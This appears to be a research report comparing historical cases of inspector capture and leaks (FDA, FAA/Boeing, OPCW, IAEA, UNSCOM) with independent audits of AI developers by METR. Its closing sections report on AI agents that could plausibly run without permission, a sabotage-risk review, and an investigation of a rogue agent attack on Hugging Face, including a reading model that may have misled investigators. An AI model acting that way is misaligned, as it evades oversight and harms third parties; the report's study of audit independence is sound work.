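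Some companies bribed FDA staff for a better place in the review queue. Charles Chang, a branch chief who could influence which reviewer handled an application, accepted gifts that included computer equipment and a trip around the world. Other staff took cash. The bribes were tiny compared with the value of a few months' head start, as the economic models predict when nobody checks a supervisor's work. The companies mostly bought faster reviews, and this kind of favoritism is hard to detect because every file still contains the right documents.

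A generic-drug company called Mylan, not the FDA, discovered the bribery. Mylan noticed that rivals' applications kept overtaking its own and hired private detectives, who searched Chang's household rubbish. In 1988 it took the evidence to a House subcommittee led by John Dingell. Chang and several colleagues pleaded guilty, and a court convicted the division's former director, Marvin Seife, of lying about meals that drug executives had bought him.

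Investigators then found that some companies had also faked their evidence. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals, for example, had submitted a brand-name drug for testing in place of its own copy. This could deceive even an honest reviewer, because reviewers saw only the results the company sent in.

The FDA began to review applications in the order they arrived and to inspect factories before approving their products. In 1992 Congress passed the Generic Drug Enforcement Act, which introduced debarment. Anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with drug approval may never again work for a drug company in any capacity. A company convicted of such a crime can't submit applications for generic drugs for one to ten years. Kun Chae Bae, a former company president who had paid an FDA official, challenged his lifetime ban, but an appeals court upheld it as a way of protecting the public.

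No bribery on a similar scale has come to light in the FDA's generic-drug division since. Debarment may have helped, because people could lose their careers and companies their future products, and neither can treat that as a cost of doing business. But the prosecutions and the new rules on the order of review came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much debarment achieved. It also did not stop companies from deceiving honest reviewers. In 2013 the American arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer, pleaded guilty to charges that included false statements to the FDA and paid $500 million in all.

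### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

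Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the 737 MAX without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required any. The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful, and its chief technical pilot persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. When MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but a House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

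The same committee obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, conducted a year before the FAA certified the MAX and two years before the first crash. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists, so the deference extended beyond Boeing's employees.

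MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it on the ground for 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A jury acquitted Boeing's chief technical pilot in 2022. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the settlement. After a proposed guilty plea fell through, they made a new deal with the company, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

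Congress changed the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve each new representative and assign them an FAA adviser, and managers who pressure representatives can be fined. Congress also asked for an independent panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference harder. It found that Boeing could still retaliate against representatives, particularly through pay and the order of layoffs. A month before the report, a fuselage panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that secured it. That failure happened in manufacturing, not design approval, so it is little evidence of how well the 2020 law works.

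An AI auditor employed by another organisation is less exposed to pressure from the developer than Boeing's representatives were to pressure from Boeing, because the developer doesn't set the auditor's salary. But the auditor may depend just as much on the developer's knowledge. If the auditor's employer lacks the staff or computing power to run its own tests, the auditor has to rely on the developer's choice of tests and account of the results. The FAA likewise saw mostly what Boeing chose to pass on.

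### How the inspectors were captured and who noticed

Each case had one main mechanism, though most had traces of others.

| Case | Main mechanism | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG and the PCAOB | Jobs | The suspicions of a partner at KPMG |
| Examiners at the New York Fed | Deference | A review after the crash, then an examiner's recordings |
| Bansal's leaks to Goldman | Jobs | An investigation by Goldman's compliance staff |
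| Generic drugs | Money | A rival's private detectives |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Dependence on the company's expertise | Two crashes |

The inspectorates' routine controls exposed none of these cases. Beim's review came closest to being such a control, but the New York Fed commissioned it only after a financial crisis. An AI auditing system would probably also depend heavily on outsiders and company insiders to expose capture, and would need to give them a safe place to report.

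In both cases where capture worked mainly through jobs, the inspector kept receiving confidential material after moving, from a friend who had stayed behind. Sweet got it from Holder, Holder later got it from Wada, and Bansal got it from Gross. A cooling-off period delays the person who leaves, but it doesn't stop a remaining colleague from passing on information. Wada was working on a different firm when he read out the KPMG list, so he might have had nothing to pass on if the PCAOB had restricted each list to the team that needed it.

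Managers were often more deferential than the inspectors under them. Segarra's complaint was about her superiors, and FAA managers overruled specialists who had objected. Rotating embedded staff would do little about that. An AI audit firm's director, who negotiates access and worries about renewal, may have more reason to soften a report than an analyst embedded at the developer. One remedy would be to let analysts publish a dissent or send it to whoever runs the back-checks.

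### Why scandals are a poor guide to how common capture is

Investigators wrote these histories because something had gone wrong, so the histories do not compare captured inspectorates with ones that worked well. Suppose 100 inspectorates let their staff join the companies they inspect, another 100 forbid it, and four in each group end in scandal. The ban made no difference to the number of scandals, but some of those in the first group will involve a job offer, and someone who read only the case files could easily conclude that job offers cause capture. Tabakovic and Wollmann's patent study is better evidence on whether they do, because it did not start from scandals.

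Some kinds of capture are also much easier to discover than others. A bribe leaves a payment and a stolen list leaves an email, but an examiner who sincerely accepts a bank's explanation leaves nothing suspicious in the file. Nobody knows the true discovery rates, but as an illustration, if half of all bribery cases came to light and only one in twenty cases of deference did, then ten known cases of bribery and one of deference would mean that there were twenty of each. An economist quoted in International Tax Review's *KPMG US settles PCAOB case for $50 million* suspected that there were "many undiscovered frauds".

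Hindsight distorts the record in the other direction, because investigators search years of messages for signs of pressure after a crash, and they will find some at almost any company. The Boeing survey is more useful than an embarrassing email because Boeing conducted it before the crashes and asked many people the same questions. But without similar surveys from manufacturers whose aircraft did not crash, nobody can say whether 39% was unusually high.

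Only the KPMG affair came close to producing a measurement of the damage, because the PCAOB inspected ten more banks to replace the ones on the stolen list. But the PCAOB already knew about the cheating by then. To find out how often capture goes unnoticed, an inspectorate would have to re-examine a random sample of its clean reports before anyone complained, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

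## How inspectorates keep confidential information, and how they have lost it

Re-examining an inspector's clean reports means showing the inspected organization's secrets to more people. Weapons inspectorates have dealt with this problem for decades, because governments let them into chemical plants and nuclear sites only if they protect military and commercial secrets. Their confidentiality rules are detailed, and some of their failures are well documented.

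### What chemical weapons inspectors may see, record and keep

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories as well as military sites. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets the basic secrecy rules, so the OPCW and the party being inspected don't have to negotiate them before each visit.

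Inspectors may request only the information they need, and may not record anything they come across by accident that is unrelated to compliance. Every job at the OPCW has a written description of the confidential information its holder needs. The OPCW must give a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see information about activities there. As far as it can, it also stores files in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant, so that a thief might learn how a process works but not whose it is.

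Staff sign secrecy agreements that run until five years after they leave. The annex separately forbids them to disclose what they learned on the job and sets no end date.

The more detailed policy, OPCW (2017), divides confidential information into three levels by the harm disclosure could do to the treaty, a country or a company.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
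| Restricted | Some harm | Routine confidential letters, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished production technology, inspection reports, plans for coming inspections |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, site photographs, lists of customers |

The list includes the inspectorate's own plans, which is sensible given KPMG's use of a stolen list of coming inspections. Whatever a document's level, people may see it only if they need it for their work, so clearance for Highly Protected material about one plant gives no right to see the same kind of material about another.

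The country that supplies information chooses its classification level and has a reason to set it too high. But the policy forbids using classification to conceal a violation, or to block reports that the treaty entitles other members to receive. A high classification restricts how inspectors handle a document, but they can still base their verdict on it. An AI developer's right to redact is more powerful in one respect, because it can remove the evidence for a verdict from the only version of the report that outsiders will read.

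The most sensitive papers may never leave the plant. Inspectors can read them during the visit, and the plant then keeps them locked up, so nobody can steal them by breaking into the OPCW. But a second team can't check the first team's reading without going back to the site, and it has to trust that nobody has altered the papers in the meantime.

If someone appears to have broken the rules, the OPCW's director-general must investigate and can discipline the person. In serious cases, the director-general can also lift the immunity that protects international officials from prosecution. But the organisation is not liable for what its staff leak, so a company whose valuable process is leaked can't claim compensation from it. A Confidentiality Commission appointed by the treaty's member countries considers breaches that involve both a country and the organisation. It held its 27th annual meeting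 in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

An AI developer could insist on a contract that makes the auditor liable for leaks. That would give the auditor a reason to invest in security, but a non-profit with a few million dollars could never repay the value of a leaked training method.

### Managed access, step by step

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that let the inspector settle a question without seeing unrelated secrets. The treaty's fullest version applies to challenge inspections, in which one country suspects another of a violation and demands an inspection of a particular site. The procedure, as set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, runs roughly like this:

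1. The inspected country learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country.
2. The two sides agree on a boundary around the site. Inspectors watch the exits, photograph the traffic and may inspect departing vehicles, though not people or their private cars.
3. Site staff brief the inspectors and point out equipment, documents or areas that they consider sensitive and irrelevant. The inspectors then write a plan that names the places they want to enter.
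4. The two sides negotiate access place by place, starting with the least intrusive method that might answer the question. The country must let the inspectors inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival.
5. The country may remove papers from offices, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether certain banned or controlled chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose only a set number of buildings or rooms to enter. In exceptional cases it may admit a single inspector to part of the site.
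6. For anything it has withheld, the country must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it isn't hiding a violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Without the duty to offer other proof, managed access would amount to a right to refuse. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that withheld its training logs would still have to find another way to answer the auditor's question. However, the treaty doesn't guarantee that the alternative proof will be good enough, and inspectors can't enter by force.

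Each protective measure also hides something an inspector might need. If a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter five, they have a 25% chance of picking the one that contains an illegal laboratory. If the evidence is spread over three buildings, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to 60%. These figures assume the inspectors choose at random. But they can pick the buildings themselves, so a tip or an odd entry in the traffic log would improve their odds, and the country can't know in advance which rooms to clear.

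Limiting sample analysis to listed chemicals protects a company's secret compounds, but an inspector may then miss a weapon that nobody has listed yet. A Novichok nerve agent was used in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the treaty's lists did not cover agents of that kind until 2020. An AI auditor whose contract allows tests only for known dangerous behaviours could likewise miss unknown ones. Admitting only one inspector means fewer people learn the secret, but it leaves nobody to contradict that inspector's account, which makes honest mistakes and collusion harder to detect.

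The 108 hours would be a serious weakness in an AI audit. It is hard to dismantle a nerve-agent plant and remove every trace of it in four and a half days, but someone can delete a folder of training logs in seconds. The developer would need to preserve its records from the moment an auditor asks for them, and preferably at all times.

No country has tested the procedure in a real challenge inspection. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that escorts OPCW inspectors around American companies, notes in its guide for industry that none had taken place anywhere in the world. Britain rehearsed the procedure at its own military sites before the treaty was signed and judged that it could work. Both sides in those rehearsals served the same government, so although they showed that a site can admit inspectors and still protect its secrets, they did not show that inspectors would catch a determined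 cheat.

### The nuclear agency's rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1991 its inspectors learned that Iraq had run part of a secret weapons programme at sites they had been visiting. The agency responded with a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints it alongside the older agreements.

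Under Article 7 of the protocol, a country can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, keep a site safe or prevent the spread of information that would help others build a weapon. These arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if inspectors are already at a site and want to see another part of it. A country that can't admit inspectors to certain places must try to satisfy them by other means, such as letting them take samples at an adjacent location.

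Article 15 requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, which must cover staff contracts and what happens after a suspected breach. The agency's board, made up of member governments, approves the regime and reviews it periodically. The governments whose secrets are at stake therefore have some say over the rules, but no single country can write them for its own inspections.

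The agency has also restricted access among its own staff since 1965. Under that year's rules, an inspector who learns a commercial secret may share it only with the director general and with colleagues the director general has authorised because they need it for their work. The board may receive only as much specific information about a country as the agency's task requires. It may publish summary lists of what the agency is monitoring, but releasing anything further requires the consent of every country directly concerned.

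Most AI audits have no equivalent of the board, which can see more than the public can and isn't the party under inspection. Inspectors who can't publish their evidence can still try to convince the board. But its members are governments with their own interests, and its confidential reports regularly reach journalists within hours.

Countries can also reject individual inspectors. Under the older agreements, the agency proposes a name and the country has 30 days to accept or refuse. Under the Additional Protocol, the country has three months to object, and if it doesn't respond, it is considered to have accepted. A country can also ask the agency to withdraw an inspector it has already accepted.

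The right to reject inspectors protects a country from those it suspects of spying, but a country can also use it to get rid of good ones. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He called the step unprecedented but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed it. The agency can complain to its board if repeated refusals impede inspections, but the process is slow.

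AI developers will probably ask for a similar veto, and they will sometimes have good reason, for example if an auditor is about to marry an engineer at a rival company. But if developers didn't have to give reasons, they could remove strict auditors one at a time, which is a form of auditor shopping. It would be safer to require developers to give their reasons to the body that assigns auditors, and let that body decide.

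### Spying through the inspections of Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies, so it relied on governments for intelligence. Governments also lent it many of its experts and kept paying them.

Iraq hid a lot from UNSCOM's inspectors, so by 1996 they had begun to intercept Iraqi radio traffic to learn what security units were moving, and where. Several governments supplied equipment and expertise. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes. According to The Washington Post, US intelligence had hidden equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used that equipment to listen to the Iraqi military for about three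 years without telling UNSCOM. The US government maintained that its intelligence work had supported the inspections.

Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States and other countries had pressed for information that had little to do with banned weapons, such as Saddam Hussein's movements. His account is strong evidence because he had good reason to defend UNSCOM's reputation. The damage the spying did is harder to judge, because Iraq had accused the inspectors of espionage for years and had already stopped cooperating before they left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing began. They never returned under UNSCOM, and the news that some of the accusations were true made it much harder to argue that they should.

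In December 1999, the UN replaced UNSCOM with a commission called UNMOVIC, whose staff it employed directly. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return.

No secrecy agreement would have stopped a device the inspectors didn't know about. AI auditors will also bring tools made by others, including software that reads a developer's records, and the toolmaker could be a rival of the developer or have links to a foreign government. Staff on loan are also a risk, because an auditor who will return to a government ministry or a rival developer next year still has to please that employer.

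### Two chemical weapons inspectors and the Douma report

In April 2018 an attack killed 43 civilians in the Syrian town of Douma. An OPCW fact-finding team reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two months later a group of academics who disputed such findings published an internal OPCW engineering assessment on their website. According to the assessment, someone had more likely placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand than dropped them from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack.

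The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people and examined emails and computer files. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blames two former staff members, whom it calls Inspector A and Inspector B. Both have since spoken publicly under their own names, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan.

Henderson wrote the assessment. The investigators found that he had helped the fact-finding team but was not a member, and that its leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He then recruited university professors to study the cylinders, travelled to meet them while on leave and exchanged drafts with them through his personal email. He said he had given them only public material, but forensic analysis of his USB drive found documents and images classified as Highly Protected. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues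 who had no need to see it.

Whelan had been on the team and helped draft its interim report. He left the OPCW in August 2018, and the investigators concluded that he then kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff, some of whom had no need to know it. Neither man cooperated with the inquiry. It did not find enough evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website, and nobody has publicly established who did.

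The inspectors answered that the OPCW had suppressed legitimate doubts. A document circulated at the United Nations (2020) summarises a statement in which Henderson said that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened. He added that he did not consider himself a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard. Whelan (2026) objects that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who in his account had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He wrote to the director-general about this in March 2019 and received a reply in June reminding him of his secrecy agreement. During later legal proceedings he learned of an internal email relaying the director-general's instruction "to not engage with this person."

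In *Analytical Points* (2019), a panel convened by the campaign group Courage Foundation supported the inspectors and complained that many who had worked on Douma had no part in the final report. The OPCW replied that most of the analysis took place in the last seven months of the investigation, after both men had stopped working on the case, so they had not seen the evidence they were criticising. The blog Al-Bab, which is as hostile to Whelan as the Courage Foundation is friendly, argues in *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026) that the final report dealt with most of the material he accused the OPCW of suppressing.

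Whelan challenged his punishment, which included a lifetime ban on working for the OPCW, at the International Labour Organization's tribunal for staff of international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal ordered the OPCW to withdraw the sanction and pay him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had asked for, because the disciplinary process had been unfair. The tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma, so its decision doesn't show that his criticisms were right, but it weakens the 2020 inquiry as evidence against him. The findings about Henderson are better supported, since they include the contents of a USB drive.

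A later OPCW investigation supports the organisation's original conclusion. UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reports that the investigation found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out the attack. A separate OPCW team carried out the investigation, but it answered to the same director-general, so its findings were unlikely to persuade those who thought the organisation had been captured.

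Secrecy made the quarrel much harder to settle. The OPCW could not publish the witness interviews or name the experts it had consulted, and the inspectors could not show their evidence without breaking their agreements, so outsiders had to decide whom to trust. The confidentiality annex provides a commission for countries whose secrets leak, but no comparable body for an inspector who thinks a report has left something out. After the affair the OPCW strengthened its confidentiality training, made staff confirm their obligations every year and began to review its rules. Those changes may prevent another leak, but they do not create a body for dissenting inspectors.

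An AI auditor who disagreed with a report could take the objection to whoever runs the back-checks, but only if the back-checkers had the same clearance as the auditor. The back-checkers would also need the evidence gathered after the auditor left, because an objection that was reasonable when the auditor left may no longer be reasonable in light of that evidence.

The OPCW has lost information in other ways too. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister read out part of a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury poisoning. He said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ, and suggested that it had poisoned the victims. As Al-Bab recounts, the OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to check the laboratory's work. The leaked sentence was accurate but badly misleading by itself. That same month Dutch authorities caught four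 Russian intelligence officers in a car park beside the OPCW's headquarters, trying to break into its wireless network.

### Iran's accusations against the nuclear agency

For many years, Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking. In 2010 it barred two inspectors, saying they had disclosed information too early and reported falsely on an experiment. The agency stood by the report and expressed full confidence in both inspectors. After the murder of an Iranian nuclear scientist in January 2012, an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that the killers might have used information from UN bodies, including the agency's interviews with scientists. Yukiya Amano, the agency's head at the time, denied releasing the scientist's name.

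The accusations grew more serious in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. Shortly before the attack, Iranian media had published what they said were stolen Israeli documents, and claimed these showed that the agency had passed scientists' names to Israel. Iran also blamed the agency's critical reports for helping to bring about the war. Grossi rejected that charge and said the reports gave no basis for military action.

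No public evidence shows that the names came from the agency, and Israel had other ways to learn them. The Security Council named two prominent scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi, in a 2007 sanctions list, and Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. But a government that received such names from an inspector would have strong reason to hide it, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the agency is innocent.

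A leak in the opposite direction, to the inspected party, is better documented. Grossi told the board in a May 2025 report that the agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran could have used them to learn what inspectors already knew and prepare its answers, much as KPMG used its list. Inspectorates therefore also need to keep secrets from the parties they inspect, though they tend to write their secrecy rules to protect those parties.

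Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, and the remaining inspectors left. The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the board passed another critical resolution. Iran had other motives for restricting inspections, including anger that the agency had not condemned the attacks. But the dispute illustrates how an accusation of leaking can give the inspected party a reason to shut inspectors out, even if no one proves it. An AI auditor could protect itself by keeping complete records of who opened which file, so that it could at least show an independent investigator that a secret had probably not come from its staff.

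### The chemist who traded on drug approvals

Cheng Yi Liang was a chemist at the FDA, where he could look up the progress of drug applications in an internal tracking system. The FDA's decisions often move drug companies' share prices. According to the SEC, Liang used what he found to trade ahead of 27 announcements about 19 companies between 2006 and 2011, and made or avoided losing more than $3.6 million. He traded through accounts in other people's names, including his mother's.

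Investigators eventually installed software on Liang's work computer that captured images of his screen, so they could match what he read with what he bought. In 2011 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud and to making false statements. The false statements charge arose because he had hidden the trades when filling out the financial disclosure forms the FDA required. In 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

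The FDA already had rules against this and made employees declare their investments, but it relied on Liang to fill in the forms truthfully. Need-to-know access would have limited him to the drugs he was working on. The FDA could also have checked its access records for people who looked up files unrelated to their work. For AI auditors, an outside body could compare those records with share trades by the auditors and their close relatives, although that would be intrusive and would miss a friend who trades on a tip.

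Liang's trades left records at a stockbroker, but an auditor who tells a rival developer about a training method over dinner leaves no such record. The most harmful leak at an AI company may therefore also be among the hardest to detect.

### Companies that share an auditor

Accounting firms routinely audit companies that compete with each other or later try to buy each other. Researchers can therefore look for signs that information moves between clients, even when nobody has caught an auditor leaking.

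Dhaliwal and co-authors (2016) studied takeovers of listed American companies. In nearly a quarter of them, the same firm audited the buyer and the target before the deal. Buyers in these deals paid a smaller premium over the target's market price than in other takeovers. When the deal was announced, the buyer's shares also did better than in other takeovers, and the target's did worse. The effects were stronger when the same local office audited both companies. This pattern is consistent with buyers learning something about the target through the shared auditor, such as the lowest price it would accept, and using it to bargain.

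Another explanation is that the shared auditor made the target's accounts easier for the buyer to understand, without revealing anything confidential. Cai and colleagues, who studied the same kind of takeover in the same year, found that the combined gain to buyer and target was larger when they shared an auditor. They concluded that a shared auditor reduces uncertainty and leads to better deals. That could explain why buyers gained, but it less easily explains why targets did worse, since a target should also benefit when a buyer has fewer doubts about it. Both explanations may be partly true.

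Geography could also account for some of the result. Two companies that use the same local office are often in the same city, where their managers may know each other and their employees may change jobs between them. Buyers also choose their targets, and they may pursue companies that share their auditor because they expect a cheap, easy deal. The study is suggestive evidence of leakage, stronger than a collection of scandals would be, but it doesn't show that any particular auditor broke a confidence.

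Aobdia (2015) found that companies with more valuable proprietary information were less likely to share an auditor with a rival. This is evidence that companies fear leaks, and the fear may be exaggerated. But managers know more than outsiders about what their auditors learn, and by avoiding a rival's auditor they gave up someone who already knew the industry.

If the companies with the most to lose avoid sharing an auditor, those that do share one will tend to have less valuable secrets. The takeover study, which examined deals between companies that shared an auditor, could therefore underestimate what would leak if everyone had to use the same few auditors, as AI developers almost have to already.

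Auditors can also unintentionally carry one client's methods to another. Compartments within the audit organisation would help, as would a rule that nobody works on two rivals at once or in quick succession. The effect was stronger among companies that shared a local office, which may be a sign that such separation matters, because people in different offices of the same firm presumably share less information about their clients.

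### Why nobody knows how often inspectors leak

No inspectorate publishes a leak rate. To calculate one, an inspectorate would have to know how many people had access to secrets, for how long, and how many of them leaked. The first two figures are easy to find, but an inspectorate can count only the leaks it discovers, and it may never discover someone who leaks carefully.

The known cases are therefore a lower bound, and as with capture, they are mostly those that left a record. Goldman's compliance staff exposed the New York Fed leak after about two months, but Liang traded for nearly five years before he was caught. If leaks often stay hidden as long as his did, some of those happening now will not come to light until the 2030s.

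A clean record would be weak evidence that AI auditors rarely leak, because there are so few of them. If 40 auditors finished their postings without a leak, the risk could still be as high as 7% per person, at the 95% confidence level. About 600 would have to finish without a leak to rule out a risk above 0.5%, the invented figure used earlier to compare rotation periods. Both calculations assume that someone would notice every leak.

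An audit body could learn more by testing its own staff. It could put a slightly different false detail in each person's copy of a harmless document, so that a leaked copy would show whose it was, or have someone pose as a journalist or recruiter and ask staff for information. Such tests would measure carelessness and willingness to talk better than professional espionage, since a trained spy would expect them. Developers now have only anecdotes to weigh against the benefits of closer auditing, and the tests would at least give them a figure.

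## What the first deep-access AI audits show about independence

AI auditors have only a short record, but they have begun to publish the terms on which developers give them access. These terms are good evidence of who controlled an audit's questions, evidence and wording, but weaker evidence of whether that control changed any findings, because no second team appears to have rechecked one of these audits yet.

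Much of this evidence concerns METR because METR has disclosed so much about its own terms. An auditor that disclosed less might look more independent than METR without being so.

### From approval to redaction

METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, and METR has said that nobody should call them audits. In October 2025 a developer could still control what METR published. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain its gpt-oss model for dangerous purposes. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had rejected any criticism.

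In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found some of the reasoning weak and suspected that Anthropic's tests had missed some misbehaviour. Anthropic sent a revised report three weeks later. METR reviewed that too, published both reviews and recommended that readers use the first. A dated review of the original text keeps the auditor's criticisms on record even if the developer later fixes the passages concerned.

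METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Some of its confidence therefore came from public evidence.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was improving.

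METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which parts of its unpublished information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which came out in May. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

The report concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without permission, though they could not have made such an operation hard to stop. A thoroughly captured auditor would probably not have published such an uncomfortable conclusion.

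METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Companies could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned these redactions only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither easy to defend nor very relevant. That would be a sensible rule if METR applied it to every claim, but METR mentions only unflattering ones. If it kept favourable claims that were just as weak, the report would be too favourable even if every sentence in it were true.

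METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. This made it harder for a customer or regulator to see which company was the most careless, and gave that company less reason to improve. But if the report had ranked the companies, the one that expected to come last would have had the most reason to stay out of it.

### Leaving without notice

Until it approved the release of its information, any company could withdraw from the pilot without public notice. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the remaining results will make the industry look better than it is. Suppose ten companies start, four have serious problems, and two of those four leave. The published report will show serious problems at two of eight companies, or 25%, when the true figure is 40%. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many companies started.

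The option of silent exit can also influence a report when nobody uses it. An auditor who presses too hard for one disclosure may lose everything else the company had agreed to share. METR offered silent exit partly to maintain good relations, and fewer companies might have joined without it. A future report could state how many companies started but not name those that left, although there are so few frontier developers that readers might easily guess which ones they were.

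### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outside investigators in after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the result. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days between late July and mid-August, on these terms:

| Subject | Terms |
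|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days planned, then four more at OpenAI's invitation |
| Questions | Seven, one of which OpenAI had asked for |
| Dates covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
| Outside the scope | How the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs |
| Access to the main model involved | None; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |
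| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine researchers, but no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free credits for using OpenAI's models |
| Published text | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work |
| Quotations | No more than 30 passages of raw reasoning, although the private report had over 100 |

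*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence did come from those seven days.

Before the investigation, The Decoder reports, METR had proposed that outside experts should be able to run the models involved in a serious incident and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, however, the investigators could not run the main model, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

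Because of the limit on quotations, the investigators had to paraphrase some of the models' reasoning. They marked each paraphrase and noted where they weren't sure what the original meant. Readers could see where they were relying on the investigators' interpretation, but could not check it.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used the free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and one of the two under investigation, read most of them. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. There is no sign that OpenAI interfered with the analysis, but the company had supplied both the evidence and the main tool for reading it, so a fault in the model could have affected both the incident and the investigation.

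The investigators tested whether their evidence was complete. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 that it had found with a simpler, broader search. They then picked 100 entries at random from a separate log and looked for each one's source in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 is large enough for this test, because if 5% of the entries had come from agents missing from the files, the sample would have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one such entry.

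### Did OpenAI control the inquiry?

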